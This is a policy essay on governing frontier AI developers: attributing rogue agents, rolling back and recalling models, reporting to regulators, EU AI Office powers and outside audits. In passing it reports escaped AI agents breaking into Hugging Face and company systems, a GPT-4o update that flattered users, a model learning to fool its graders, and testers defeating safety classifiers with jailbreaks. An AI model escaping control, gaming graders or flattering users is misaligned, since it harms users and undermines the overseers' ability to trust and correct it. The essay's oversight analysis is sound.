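A victim can't ask for an investigation without knowing whose model was responsible. Hugging Face didn't know until OpenAI came forward. The Philadelphia police had even less information, because the tip read as if a member of the public had written it and the name and contact fields were blank. GovAI wants more reliable ways to attribute agents.

Labelling agents could expose users, but this is hardly a concern when a developer tests its own models. The developer could send all test traffic from published internet addresses, so that a website owner could look up a visitor's address and see that it belongs to, say, Anthropic's test systems. But an agent that has escaped may travel through someone else's machine, as OpenAI's agents did, and then the address points to the wrong company.

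The developer therefore needs a second method that works without the agent's cooperation. It can publish a contact address for people who suspect that one of its models has been in their systems. It can then promise to search its logs for the times and network addresses they supply, and to answer within, say, 48 hours. An attacker could use this service to learn what the developer can see, so the answer should confirm or deny involvement without describing the logs. If every large developer had offered this service, Hugging Face could have asked them all on the day it found the intrusion.

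### Restricting, rolling back and recalling a model

While the investigation continues, the developer has to decide what to do with the model. EU product rules distinguish withdrawal, which stops further supply, from recall, which takes back or disables what customers already have. For a model there are also milder steps:

| Step | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict a feature | The fault affects one use, such as drug doses in Spanish | Users reach the fault another way |
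| Roll back to an earlier version | An update introduced the fault | The old version has faults of its own, or is no longer ready to run |
| Suspend the model | Nobody knows the cause, or milder steps have failed | Customers lose a service they rely on |
| Withdraw it from sale | The developer cannot make it safe for new customers | Existing customers go on using it |
| Recall it | The danger extends to everyone already using it | Downloaded copies keep working |

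Under Measure 4.2 of the EU's Code of Practice, signatories may proceed with a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon won't be, they must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the risk assessment before proceeding. The trigger for these steps is weak because each company applies its own criteria and the measure sets no deadline for reaching a judgement.

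California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers, before they began training a model, to be able to shut it down promptly and to describe in detail when they would do so. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill let developers set the conditions for a shutdown themselves. A good commitment needs both a working way to shut the model down and conditions for using it that somebody outside the company can check.

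OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update in 2025 shows the milder steps in order. The company released the update to ChatGPT on Friday 25 April, and the model became so flattering that it endorsed users' doubts and impulsive plans. Late on Sunday staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI explained afterwards that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the measured results looked good, and it had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

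Three days is quick, and was possible because a recent earlier version was ready to run. It is easier to undo a change before release. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing signs that the model was learning to fool its graders.

Some withdrawals are temporary. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but at the end of August it described customers using Fable 5 and partners with access to Mythos 5. Customers can plan around a suspension much better if the developer has said in advance what must happen before the model returns.

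Withdrawal also harms people. The firm that sells CV-screening software might find the model gone, or replaced by an older version that scores differently, so that applicants scored before and after the change are no longer comparable. A hospital that uses the model to summarise notes would suddenly have to go back to summarising them by hand. Individuals can be attached to a model too. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, and so many users protested that the company gave paying subscribers the old model back within days.

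Suspending a model also costs the developer money. A model that brings in $10 billion a year earns about $27 million a day, so a three-day suspension could cost roughly $80 million. That loss is a strong temptation to wait for more evidence, so the independent executive who owns the monitoring plan should decide whether to suspend. The cost is also a reason to start with cheap steps, such as restricting one feature when the evidence is weak. The company can move to a rollback or suspension if the fault continues.

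Business customers need as much notice of a withdrawal as its urgency allows. For a planned withdrawal, that can be months. In an emergency, the developer can only tell them immediately what has stopped, what replaces it and when they will hear more, so customers who run critical services should test the replacement in advance.

None of these steps works on a model whose weights people have downloaded. The developer can stop distributing the file, ask cloud companies to remove it, publish a warning and release a corrected version, but anybody can keep running the old one. SB 1047 therefore limited its shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled. A developer that plans to publish weights could first offer the model only through its own servers for, say, six months, while it can still roll the model back if monitoring finds a fault. People who favour open models would reply that a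 customer with its own copy is safe from sudden withdrawal. That is true, and the hospital would want that protection, but a fault discovered after publication is also permanent for everyone who doesn't update.

### A specimen clause

The vague form is short:

> We will investigate incidents thoroughly, take corrective action and, where necessary, limit access to our models.

The checkable form has to cover both the investigation and the switch:

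> When we log an incident, we will stop deleting any related records and copy them to a store that no model can alter. We will keep the model version involved for two years on an isolated system that only investigators can reach. Within 24 hours, our Chief Risk Officer will decide whether to restrict a feature, return to an earlier version or suspend the model, and will record the reasons. If the officer has not decided by then, we will return to the earlier version. If the model has contributed to a death or serious injury and no milder step removes the danger, we will suspend it within four hours of establishing that. We will keep an earlier version ready to run and rehearse the switch every three months. Within one hour of any emergency change, we will tell business customers what has stopped, what replaces it and when we will next update them. We will give them 90 days' notice of any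 other withdrawal. For each incident we report to a public authority, the board's safety committee will appoint an outside investigator within 14 days. The investigator will choose the questions and the period to examine, may interview any employee, and will publish without our approval, though we may remove details that would help someone repeat an attack. We will search our records for similar cases, plant 60 test examples among them, and publish how many of those the search found. We will restore a suspended model only after replaying the incident 300 times without a repeat. Within 90 days of detecting the incident, we will publish its cause, the fix, the replay results and any earlier statement of ours that proved wrong. We will not widen access to the model until we have published this.

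With an automatic return to an earlier version, a delayed decision no longer keeps the current model running. The earlier version could have the same fault or a worse one, so the quarterly rehearsal should put it through the tests that the current version had to pass. If a new model has no predecessor, the developer would have to name another model as the fallback before launch.

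## Dealing with regulators: regular reports, information requests and access

Regulators receive some information about a model on a schedule, such as a risk report every six months. They get the rest, which can include access to the model, only when they ask for it. A developer needs a separate promise for each, because it can plan regular reports a year ahead, but a demand may come in the worst week of an incident and cover records that the company would rather keep to itself.

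### Reports on a schedule

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office a Model Report by the day they put a model on the market. The European Commission's text requires the report to include the company's reasons for judging the risks acceptable, a description of its safeguards, and its test results, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

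The most useful item in the report may be a list of foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case would no longer hold. If a developer writes that its case depends on the model having no web access, for example, it has to update the report if it later connects the model to a browser. When a developer deliberately changes a model like this, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version.

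For its most capable models, a signatory must send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as at least as safe as an accepted reference model. The Code sets a limit of five business days for sending an update, but a signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may send a report or an update up to 15 business days late if it immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding.

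The three American states have narrower requirements. Large developers must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months or on another agreed schedule, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains in its summary of the Illinois act. New York also requires a disclosure statement, which is closer to a company registration than to a safety report.

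| Report | Recipient | When | Main contents | Who else can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Report (EU Code) | AI Office | At launch, then at least every six months for the most capable models | Case for accepting the risks, test results, safeguards, plans for the next six months | Officials only, under the Act's confidentiality rules |
| Internal-use summary (three states) | The agency each law designates | Every three months, or as agreed | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Officials only in California and New York |
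| Disclosure statement (New York) | Department of Financial Services | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state; renewed every two years and after material changes | Business names, addresses, certain owners, contacts for government inquiries | The public gets a list of companies that have filed |

If the developer with $50 billion in turnover launched a model on Monday 1 February 2027, its Model Report would be due that day, or by 22 February under the longer deadline. The first update would be due by 1 August. Over the year it would also send twelve internal-use summaries, four to each state, and one disclosure statement to New York. The total of about 15 documents is a small burden for a company of this size.

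A weakness of the state summaries is that they cover "any assessment", so a company that seldom assesses its internal use has little to summarise. How often it must assess that use depends mostly on its own published framework. The schedule is also negotiable, and Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to consider whether to seek a New York schedule with fewer summaries. A company that gets one should say so publicly, since outsiders would otherwise assume that officials hear from it every quarter.

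### What to disclose about internal use

OpenAI had never released the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so customers could not have noticed its behaviour. A regulator's main routine source of information about such a model is the developer's reports, yet neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what those reports should say about it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, try to specify this.

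They define an internally deployed model as one that carries out privileged tasks, such as AI research, writing training code, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems. Most earlier definitions covered only models that nobody outside the company could use, so a developer could have ended its reporting duty by releasing the model, even if the model went on rewriting the training code.

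Their proposed disclosures fall into four groups: what the models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply, and who governs their use. Since a full answer would be long, they pick four questions that should come first:

- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor for, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
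- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The answer to the last question is a number that officials can track from one report to the next. If a developer made 20,000 changes to its training code in a quarter and experts reviewed 5,000 of them, it would report 25%. If the share fell to 10% the next quarter, the regulator could infer that models were gaining more influence over their successors. This number is easy to inflate because a ten-second approval counts as much as an hour-long review, so the description of the review method is as important as the percentage.

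Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. They prefer this to a section in each model's public documentation, because research that doesn't lead to a particular release might never appear there. Regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details, while the public would get a summary. Companies will worry that rivals could learn their methods, or speed up after seeing how much computing power a competitor devotes to automated research. Giving such figures only to officials would address most of these concerns.

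It does not deal with accuracy. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can't easily verify the reports, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because the reports can be checked against their published frameworks. That seems optimistic for confidential summaries, which nobody outside the agency can check. In their own example, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A quarterly summary listing those systems as safeguards would have been truthful but misleading, because it would have missed those vulnerabilities.

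The proposal draws on research papers and what companies already publish. Nobody has tested it with a regulator yet, and the paper doesn't estimate what it would cost. But its four questions are specific enough for a developer to adopt now, and any of the three states could accept the answers as a quarterly summary.

### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to compel answers from developers of general-purpose models. Its main powers, in Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, become more intrusive in three steps.

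Under Article 91, the Commission can require the technical documentation the Act obliges developers to keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, explains that a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending a request. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026).

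**Evaluating the model.** Under Article 92, the office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk directly. It must consult the board of national authorities first. It can ask for access through the same kind of interface that customers use or by other means, and this can include access to the source code.

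Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers its own remedy during talks with the Commission, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter.

Suppose the AI Office asks the developer how well its safeguards stop requests for help with pathogens. The developer replies that its random samples contained no successful request, but doesn't say how well the safeguards stop disguised ones. The office asks for access and tries 3,000 disguised requests. If none succeeds, it can be 95% confident that the success rate for requests like these is below 0.1%. If 60 succeed, the rate is about 2%, and the developer will probably have to strengthen the safeguards or restrict the feature. The developer could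 then offer to block the topic entirely until it has a fix, and the Commission could turn the offer into an obligation. A vague offer would serve neither side, because the Commission would have to prove any breach.

A request may also arrive after the developer has deleted the evidence. It deletes ordinary conversations after 30 days, so it can't produce older ones unless staff kept them. Stopping deletion on the day a request arrives is an easy precaution.

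The AI Office has more direct powers when a developer also runs its own product, such as a chatbot built on its model. Mondaq notes that the office can then inspect premises and interview anyone involved. Requests can also start with a complaint from a company that builds on the model, like the maker of the CV-screening software. Such companies have a right to complain to the AI Office that the developer has broken the rules, for instance by withholding documentation they need.

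Neither Davis Wright Tremaine nor Wilson Sonsini lists a comparable model-testing power in the three state laws. The states rely on filed reports, penalties for false statements and, in Illinois, independent auditors.

### The first requests

The AI Office used these powers within a month. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August 2026, but the Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, had told Euractiv about them by the 26th, so they were probably announced publicly on the 29th. One set covered safety: how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The other covered copyright and training data.

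Reports differ on how many companies received them. Mondaq reports more than 30 for copyright alone. Virkkunen later gave figures of about ten for safety and about twenty for copyright, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients, and said the office had enclosed guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

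Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers received no safety request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. That may be a sensible use of limited staff, but it also lets a company avoid a binding demand by talking informally, and outsiders can't judge whether those talks were as thorough as a formal request.

The requests about the summer's break-ins also went from informal to compulsory. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before going public, as officials confirmed in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They then handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, but the public doesn't know what was missing.

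The Commission sent each company two requests and had their replies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek (2026), a French technology site. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. The 24 November date was 18 weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month or in January. The Commission still said that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies, and this had not changed by 6 December, when *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered the plans. Nobody has found that either company broke the law.

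The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, argues that the law applies from the testing phase if a developer loses control in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Four members of the European Parliament, including one who led its negotiations on the Act, say that current rules don't cover testing at all, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That looks like the Commission's most promising argument, since it rests on the developer's duties for models already on the market and doesn't require the test itself to be illegal. But it would only work if the Commission could connect the failure to one of those models.

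The reported plans cover only two companies. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports Google's September statement that a Gemini model had got into three real companies' systems during a security test. If the Commission treats that case differently, it should explain why.

### Giving governments access to a model

Before August 2026, the Commission could only ask for access, and the outcome depended on the company. That spring, OpenAI offered to let it use GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model specialised in security work. By then, four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not produced a similar offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier wouldn't say whether the Commission had requested access, or how it would protect a model that could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

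Access depended on the US government as well as on Anthropic's willingness. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that in late May Anthropic proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a US export order in June shut down several versions of the model and left ENISA without access, while some American companies kept the preview version. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, about five months after Anthropic first showed a Mythos model. By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA didn't get, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

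Britain's AI Security Institute has no power to demand anything from companies, yet in the spring it was the only European public body that could test Mythos directly. Charnock and colleagues describe why a company might welcome such tests. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, non-public versions of the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Government testers found ways past them, including coded messages and universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards on almost any topic), and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. The Bulgarian business site Investor.bg reports in *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos* that the US administration also announced agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to see models before release.

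These institutes appeal to developers partly because they can't fine anyone. A developer gets free expert testing with little legal risk, so it has good reason to show them systems it would hesitate to show the AI Office. But it can also stop sharing them. Bloomberg reported in September that the British institute had not received Mythos 5.1 either.

Some forms of access are also more useful than others. Testers who use the public version learn what an ordinary customer could do. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model is capable of, which matters if someone steals the weights or defeats the filters. Access to the classifiers lets testers look for their weak points directly. A promise of "access for governments" that doesn't specify which kind could amount to a normal customer account.

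### A request that ended up in court

OpenAI's dispute with British Columbia's privacy commissioner shows how cooperation can break down. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026, the commissioner's office asked the company for its policies and practices and its chatbot's interactions with the attacker. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), OpenAI didn't comply. The office opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce the information in September. By 30 October, OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

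OpenAI has not publicly explained its grounds, but it may have legitimate ones. It might doubt that the office has jurisdiction, or want to protect other people named in the conversations. It also faces dozens of lawsuits over the same events, and the documents could help the plaintiffs. Under the rule of law, it is normal to ask a court to settle the limits of an official's power.

The delay is harder to defend. In the same month as the commissioner's first request, OpenAI promised the Canadian government closer cooperation with police. Eight months later, an independent provincial office investigating the same case still lacked documents it had asked for. General policies are much less sensitive than one person's conversations, so a company could hand over its policies while contesting a request for the conversations. A commitment to cooperate with "lawful" requests doesn't require this,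 because the company can dispute whether any request is lawful. The commitment should set a deadline for complying or going to court, and require the company to hand over on time whatever it doesn't dispute.

### Early candour and its legal price

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their break-ins early and still face formal investigations. That was probably the right outcome for the public, since a company shouldn't be able to escape scrutiny by reporting an incident early. But other developers will have noticed that early reporting didn't spare either company an investigation.

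Suppose the imaginary developer has had an incident that could bring the maximum EU fine of $1.5 billion, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the authorities would find out by themselves. Staying silent then has an expected cost of $450 million. If reporting the incident carries a 50% chance of the full fine, its expected cost is $750 million, and a company that cared only about money would keep quiet. To make reporting cheaper, a safe harbour would have to bring the expected fine after a report below $450 million. The law could also raise the penalty for concealment. If hiding an incident doubled the fine, the expected cost of silence would rise to $900 million and reporting would be cheaper.

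Article 101 of the AI Act, which covers fines on developers of general-purpose models, doesn't mention whether the developer reported its own breach. Article 99, which covers fines on most other companies, tells authorities to consider this. The Commission could still give developers credit for self-reporting, but they can't count on it.

Aviation has a tested model for self-reporting. American pilots who unintentionally break a safety rule can report it within ten days to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator then normally waives the penalty, unless the case involved a crime or an accident, or the pilot had broken the rules in the previous five years. Much of the system's success comes from NASA having no power to punish anyone.

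An AI version would need some changes. Removing a company's name does little to hide its identity when only a handful of companies could have trained the model. Unlike pilots, who report on themselves, companies would be reporting decisions by executives who may prefer to keep them quiet. The protection would also have to hold across jurisdictions. A waiver from the AI Office wouldn't bind California's attorney general or a Canadian court. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's office may pass incident reports to other authorities at its discretion.

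That is a reason to run a small pilot of the narrow kind of safe harbour, covering only near misses and late or incomplete first reports. One authority could waive its own penalties for two years, provided the developer keeps the evidence. It would then count the reports it had received and work out what share of known incidents it had first heard about from outsiders. If that share hadn't fallen, the waiver should lapse.

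### Confidentiality and conflicting laws

A Model Report can contain a company's security measures, the weak points of its safeguards and its research plans, so a leak could help thieves and competitors. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. In return, the Code gives signatories almost no right to redact the reports they send to the AI Office. New York's law lets developers redact what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the full text for five years.

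This arrangement protects the companies well, but it leaves the public relying on officials who may lack the time to read everything. Publishing a summary alongside each confidential report, as Charnock and colleagues suggest, would help. If a company claimed in the summary that experts review most changes to the training code but gave a figure of 25% in the report, the regulator would have evidence of a misleading statement.

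The Code allows redactions that national security laws require, and those laws may be American. The Mythos export order was an early example of how far they can reach. The EU had no power to demand access at the time. Now it could do so under Article 92 while Washington forbade it, and the developer would have to break one side's law or leave its market. An EU official admitted to AFP that the problem could recur, according to The New Indian Express. The politics are also tense because President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

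A developer can't promise to resolve a dispute between governments, but it can name the law that prevents it from answering, apply for permission at once and offer whatever that law still allows, such as written test results or a demonstration. Those steps would help the regulator tell whether the law really prevents an answer or is being used as an excuse. In the Mythos case, a dated record of when Anthropic applied and when Washington replied would show how much of the five months each side was responsible for.

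### When one filing can satisfy several authorities

California, New York and Illinois let a developer follow a designated federal standard instead of some state rules. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reports. According to Wilson Sonsini, Illinois also requires the federal standard to match its rules on risk assessment and independent audits.

If the federal government adopted a strict incident-reporting standard that did not cover audits, and California and New York both designated it, a developer could follow that one standard for incidents in those two states. It would still have to meet Illinois's own requirements and send New York a copy of each federal report. In all three states, failing to meet a chosen federal standard would break state law.

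These conditions address the main concern about equivalence, which is that companies will follow the weakest regime and claim that this satisfies the others. The Illinois version is the most protective, but it may never take effect because no current federal rule comes close to requiring outside audits.

No similar arrangement links the American laws with the EU's. The Code lets signatories rely on some international standards, but an American filing doesn't replace a European one. Developers can partly make up for this by preparing one internal-use report that meets the most demanding rules and sending it to every authority. Any damaging fact would then reach four authorities at once, which is good for the public but gives company lawyers a reason to resist.

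### Regulators who are skilled but not captured

Additional reports are useful only if someone competent reads them. In July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office to 200 people, including 100 working on safety. The New Indian Express reports that the office had about 125 people in October 2026, even though the Commission had announced 38 additional staff in July, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

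Whether that is enough depends on how many models the office has to follow. The Code's drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have the heaviest duties. If 15 companies each sent two Model Reports a year, and each report took four officials four weeks, reading them would take about 11 people full time. The drafters also cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. Two hundred models with two reports a year each would take about 145 people, more than the whole office. The Commission can avoid this by raising the threshold, as the drafters suggested, and concentrating on the strongest models.

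Testing models takes rarer skills than reading reports. The drafters cited the example of Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays unusually high salaries for government work and sends recruiters to California to hire from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their advice makes sense, but the people examining a company may then be former employees who hope to return.

Movement between companies, research groups and government is already common. In a report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues advise California on how to implement SB 53. According to its author notes, one author has since joined the state's emergency office, which receives the SB 53 reports, another has moved to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI. These moves don't show that anyone biased their advice, and the state benefits from an official who knows the law in detail. But people in such a small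 circle may come to share assumptions about what is reasonable to ask of a developer.

Funding can create similar ties. Large developers will each pay a proportionate share of the cost of New York's new office, which gives it a steady budget without using taxpayers' money. The risk is limited because the payments are compulsory, so a company can't withdraw them after an unwelcome decision.

Close contact can also replace enforcement. An official said the AI Office intends to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Before August, researchers and campaign groups wrote to the Commission urging it to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, argued that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. By that measure, the office has done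 reasonably well, with formal requests in its first month and proceedings planned by its fifth. The next test is whether it publishes its findings, because outsiders would struggle to tell a private settlement after months of private talks from a failure to act.

Informal dialogue with regulators is useful because officials who know a company's engineers can get an answer within hours in an emergency, and a conversation can clear up a misunderstanding that would take weeks to resolve by letter. If companies published the dates and subjects of their meetings with regulators, journalists and lawmakers could compare those meetings with what the regulator did afterwards.

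### A specimen clause

A vague version might read:

> We maintain a constructive dialogue with regulators and cooperate with lawful requests for information.

A checkable version would be:

> Our Chief Risk Officer will sign every report we send to a public authority. Every 90 days, and within ten days of any significant change, we will report to the EU AI Office and the responsible authorities in California, New York and Illinois on our own use of our models. We will state which worrying behaviours we monitor for and what we did about them, how our internal models' abilities differ from those of our public models, and which safeguards apply. We will also state what share of changes to our training systems a human expert reviewed, and how. We will publish a summary within 30 days. When an authority sends us a written request, we will stop deleting relevant records that day. We will answer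 in full by the authority's deadline, or within 30 days if there is none. If we dispute part of a request, we will hand over the rest on time and, within 30 days, either comply with the disputed part or ask a court to decide. If another country's law prevents us from answering or giving access, we will name that law within two working days, apply for permission within five, and offer whatever the law still allows. When an authority has the legal power to test a model, we will give it access within ten working days, including to a version without safeguards. Until then, we will not widen access to that model in that authority's territory. We will not hire any official who supervised us in the previous 12 months. Every six months we will publish the number of requests from each authority, our median time to answer, the number we disputed, the dates and subjects of our meetings with regulators,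 and any agreement to report less often. We will leave out a request or meeting only while the authority asks us in writing to keep it secret.

In the British Columbia case, the rule on disputed requests would have required OpenAI to hand over its general policies by March and take any objection to court in the spring. The clause covers any written request because the commissioner's first letter might not have been legally binding. However, that wording would also cover a request from an authority in a repressive state for a dissident's conversations. The company could refuse, but it would have to contest the demand in that country's courts within 30 days. A developer that operates in such places should limit the rule to a published list of authorities and announce any change to the list before making it.

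## Letting outsiders check: auditors, researchers, staff and the public

Regulators get most of their information about a model from its developer, so others need to be able to notice when the developer's account is wrong. Auditors, researchers, staff and the public can all do this, but a developer can weaken each of these checks without openly refusing anything.

| Who checks | Access they need | What they can find | How a developer can hollow it out |
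|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Internal records, interviews, the models | Broken promises and missing controls | Pick a friendly firm, narrow the scope, redact the report |
| Outside researchers | Free use of the model, including a version with few safeguards | Ways past the safeguards | Ban their accounts, delay publication, set entry rules that few can meet |
| Staff | What they already see at work | Ignored warnings and misleading reports | Forbid criticism by contract, or route complaints to the person they concern |
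| The public | A place to report and someone who reads the reports | Harm in ordinary life | Hide the form, never reply, settle claims in secret |

### The Illinois audit

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. A company that crosses that threshold later has 90 days to comply. These details come from the state senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and law firms' summaries of the signed act match it on the main points.

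Descriptions of the audit differ slightly on its scope. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of the developer's compliance with the act's obligations in general. The senate text limits the audit to one section, which covers the safety framework, the public report on each model, the summaries of internal use and the ban on misleading statements. Morrison Foerster and Wilson Sonsini also read the audit as covering the framework requirements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor would check whether the company followed its own framework when responding to an incident, but would have no direct duty to check whether the company reported the incident to the state.

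The audit also mostly checks whether a company kept promises it wrote itself. Suppose the developer with 100 million daily conversations puts its 24-hour deadline for suspending fraudsters into its framework. It acts on about 300,000 enforcement cases a year. If the auditor draws 300 of them at random and finds none late, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% were late, which still allows for nearly 3,000 late cases. If the company picks the 300 cases, the auditor can't infer anything about the rest.

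The act gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. These are sensible precautions against theft, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare documents.

The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess internal controls. It must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Senate text sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a slow audit delays publication. It also entitles state officials only to the redacted copy, even though the developer initially decides what to redact.

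The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. The text doesn't limit how many years one firm can audit the same developer, and it doesn't expressly stop the firm from selling the developer other services. The second gap may matter more. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. The text also leaves unclear what counts as a financial interest. A strict reading might disqualify an auditor that accepted free use of the developer's models, as METR did when it investigated OpenAI's breach.

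### Why New York's law has no audit

The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have imposed a similar duty, requiring large developers to hire outside auditors and send yearly reports to the attorney general. Legislators removed this requirement before they passed the bill in June 2025, after objections about the cost to developers and whether audits would work, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published the same week, called third-party risk assessments "essential", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

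The audit requirement was therefore already gone when Governor Hochul rewrote the bill, and her rewrite didn't restore it. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that she had replaced the whole text with a near copy of California's law, which had no audit requirement. The compromise that followed kept some of New York's own provisions, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

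The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and to state to what extent outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model. A developer could apparently comply even if it reported that they hardly took part.

Cost is a weak objection to audits for companies of this size. If an audit cost $5 million, the imaginary developer would earn that in less than an hour. It is harder to say whether an audit works.

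### How much an audit can establish

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the most detailed proposal so far. They grade audits by how much confidence a reader can have in the result:

| Level | Time | Access | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards switched on and off; some internal documents | Yes, with early examples |
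| 2, moderate | Months at least | Full safety arguments, samples of training logs, past incidents, interviews across departments | Expected by mid-2026, given investment |
| 3, high | Several years | Complete access to all models and freedom to examine any concern | Not yet |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Enough to detect a company that is actively deceiving the auditor | Not yet |

They recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced ones. Audits at these levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. People who distrust AI companies are often worried about deception, so an audit report that doesn't state its level could reassure them too much. Financial auditors have faced this problem for decades, because the public tends to think a clean audit rules out fraud.

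Illinois doesn't set a level, and the Senate text doesn't expressly give the auditor the right to run the model. One firm might spend three weeks reading documents while another spends six months repeating the company's tests, and both reports might satisfy the law.

A careful audit can also examine the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer runs many versions at once, so an audit may be right about the main chatbot but miss a riskier internal model. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a model that customers never used. Small changes after an audit can also make its conclusion wrong, so Brundage and colleagues recommend that each report list its assumptions, as an EU Model Report does, and expire when one of them no longer holds.

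### Who pays, and who is qualified

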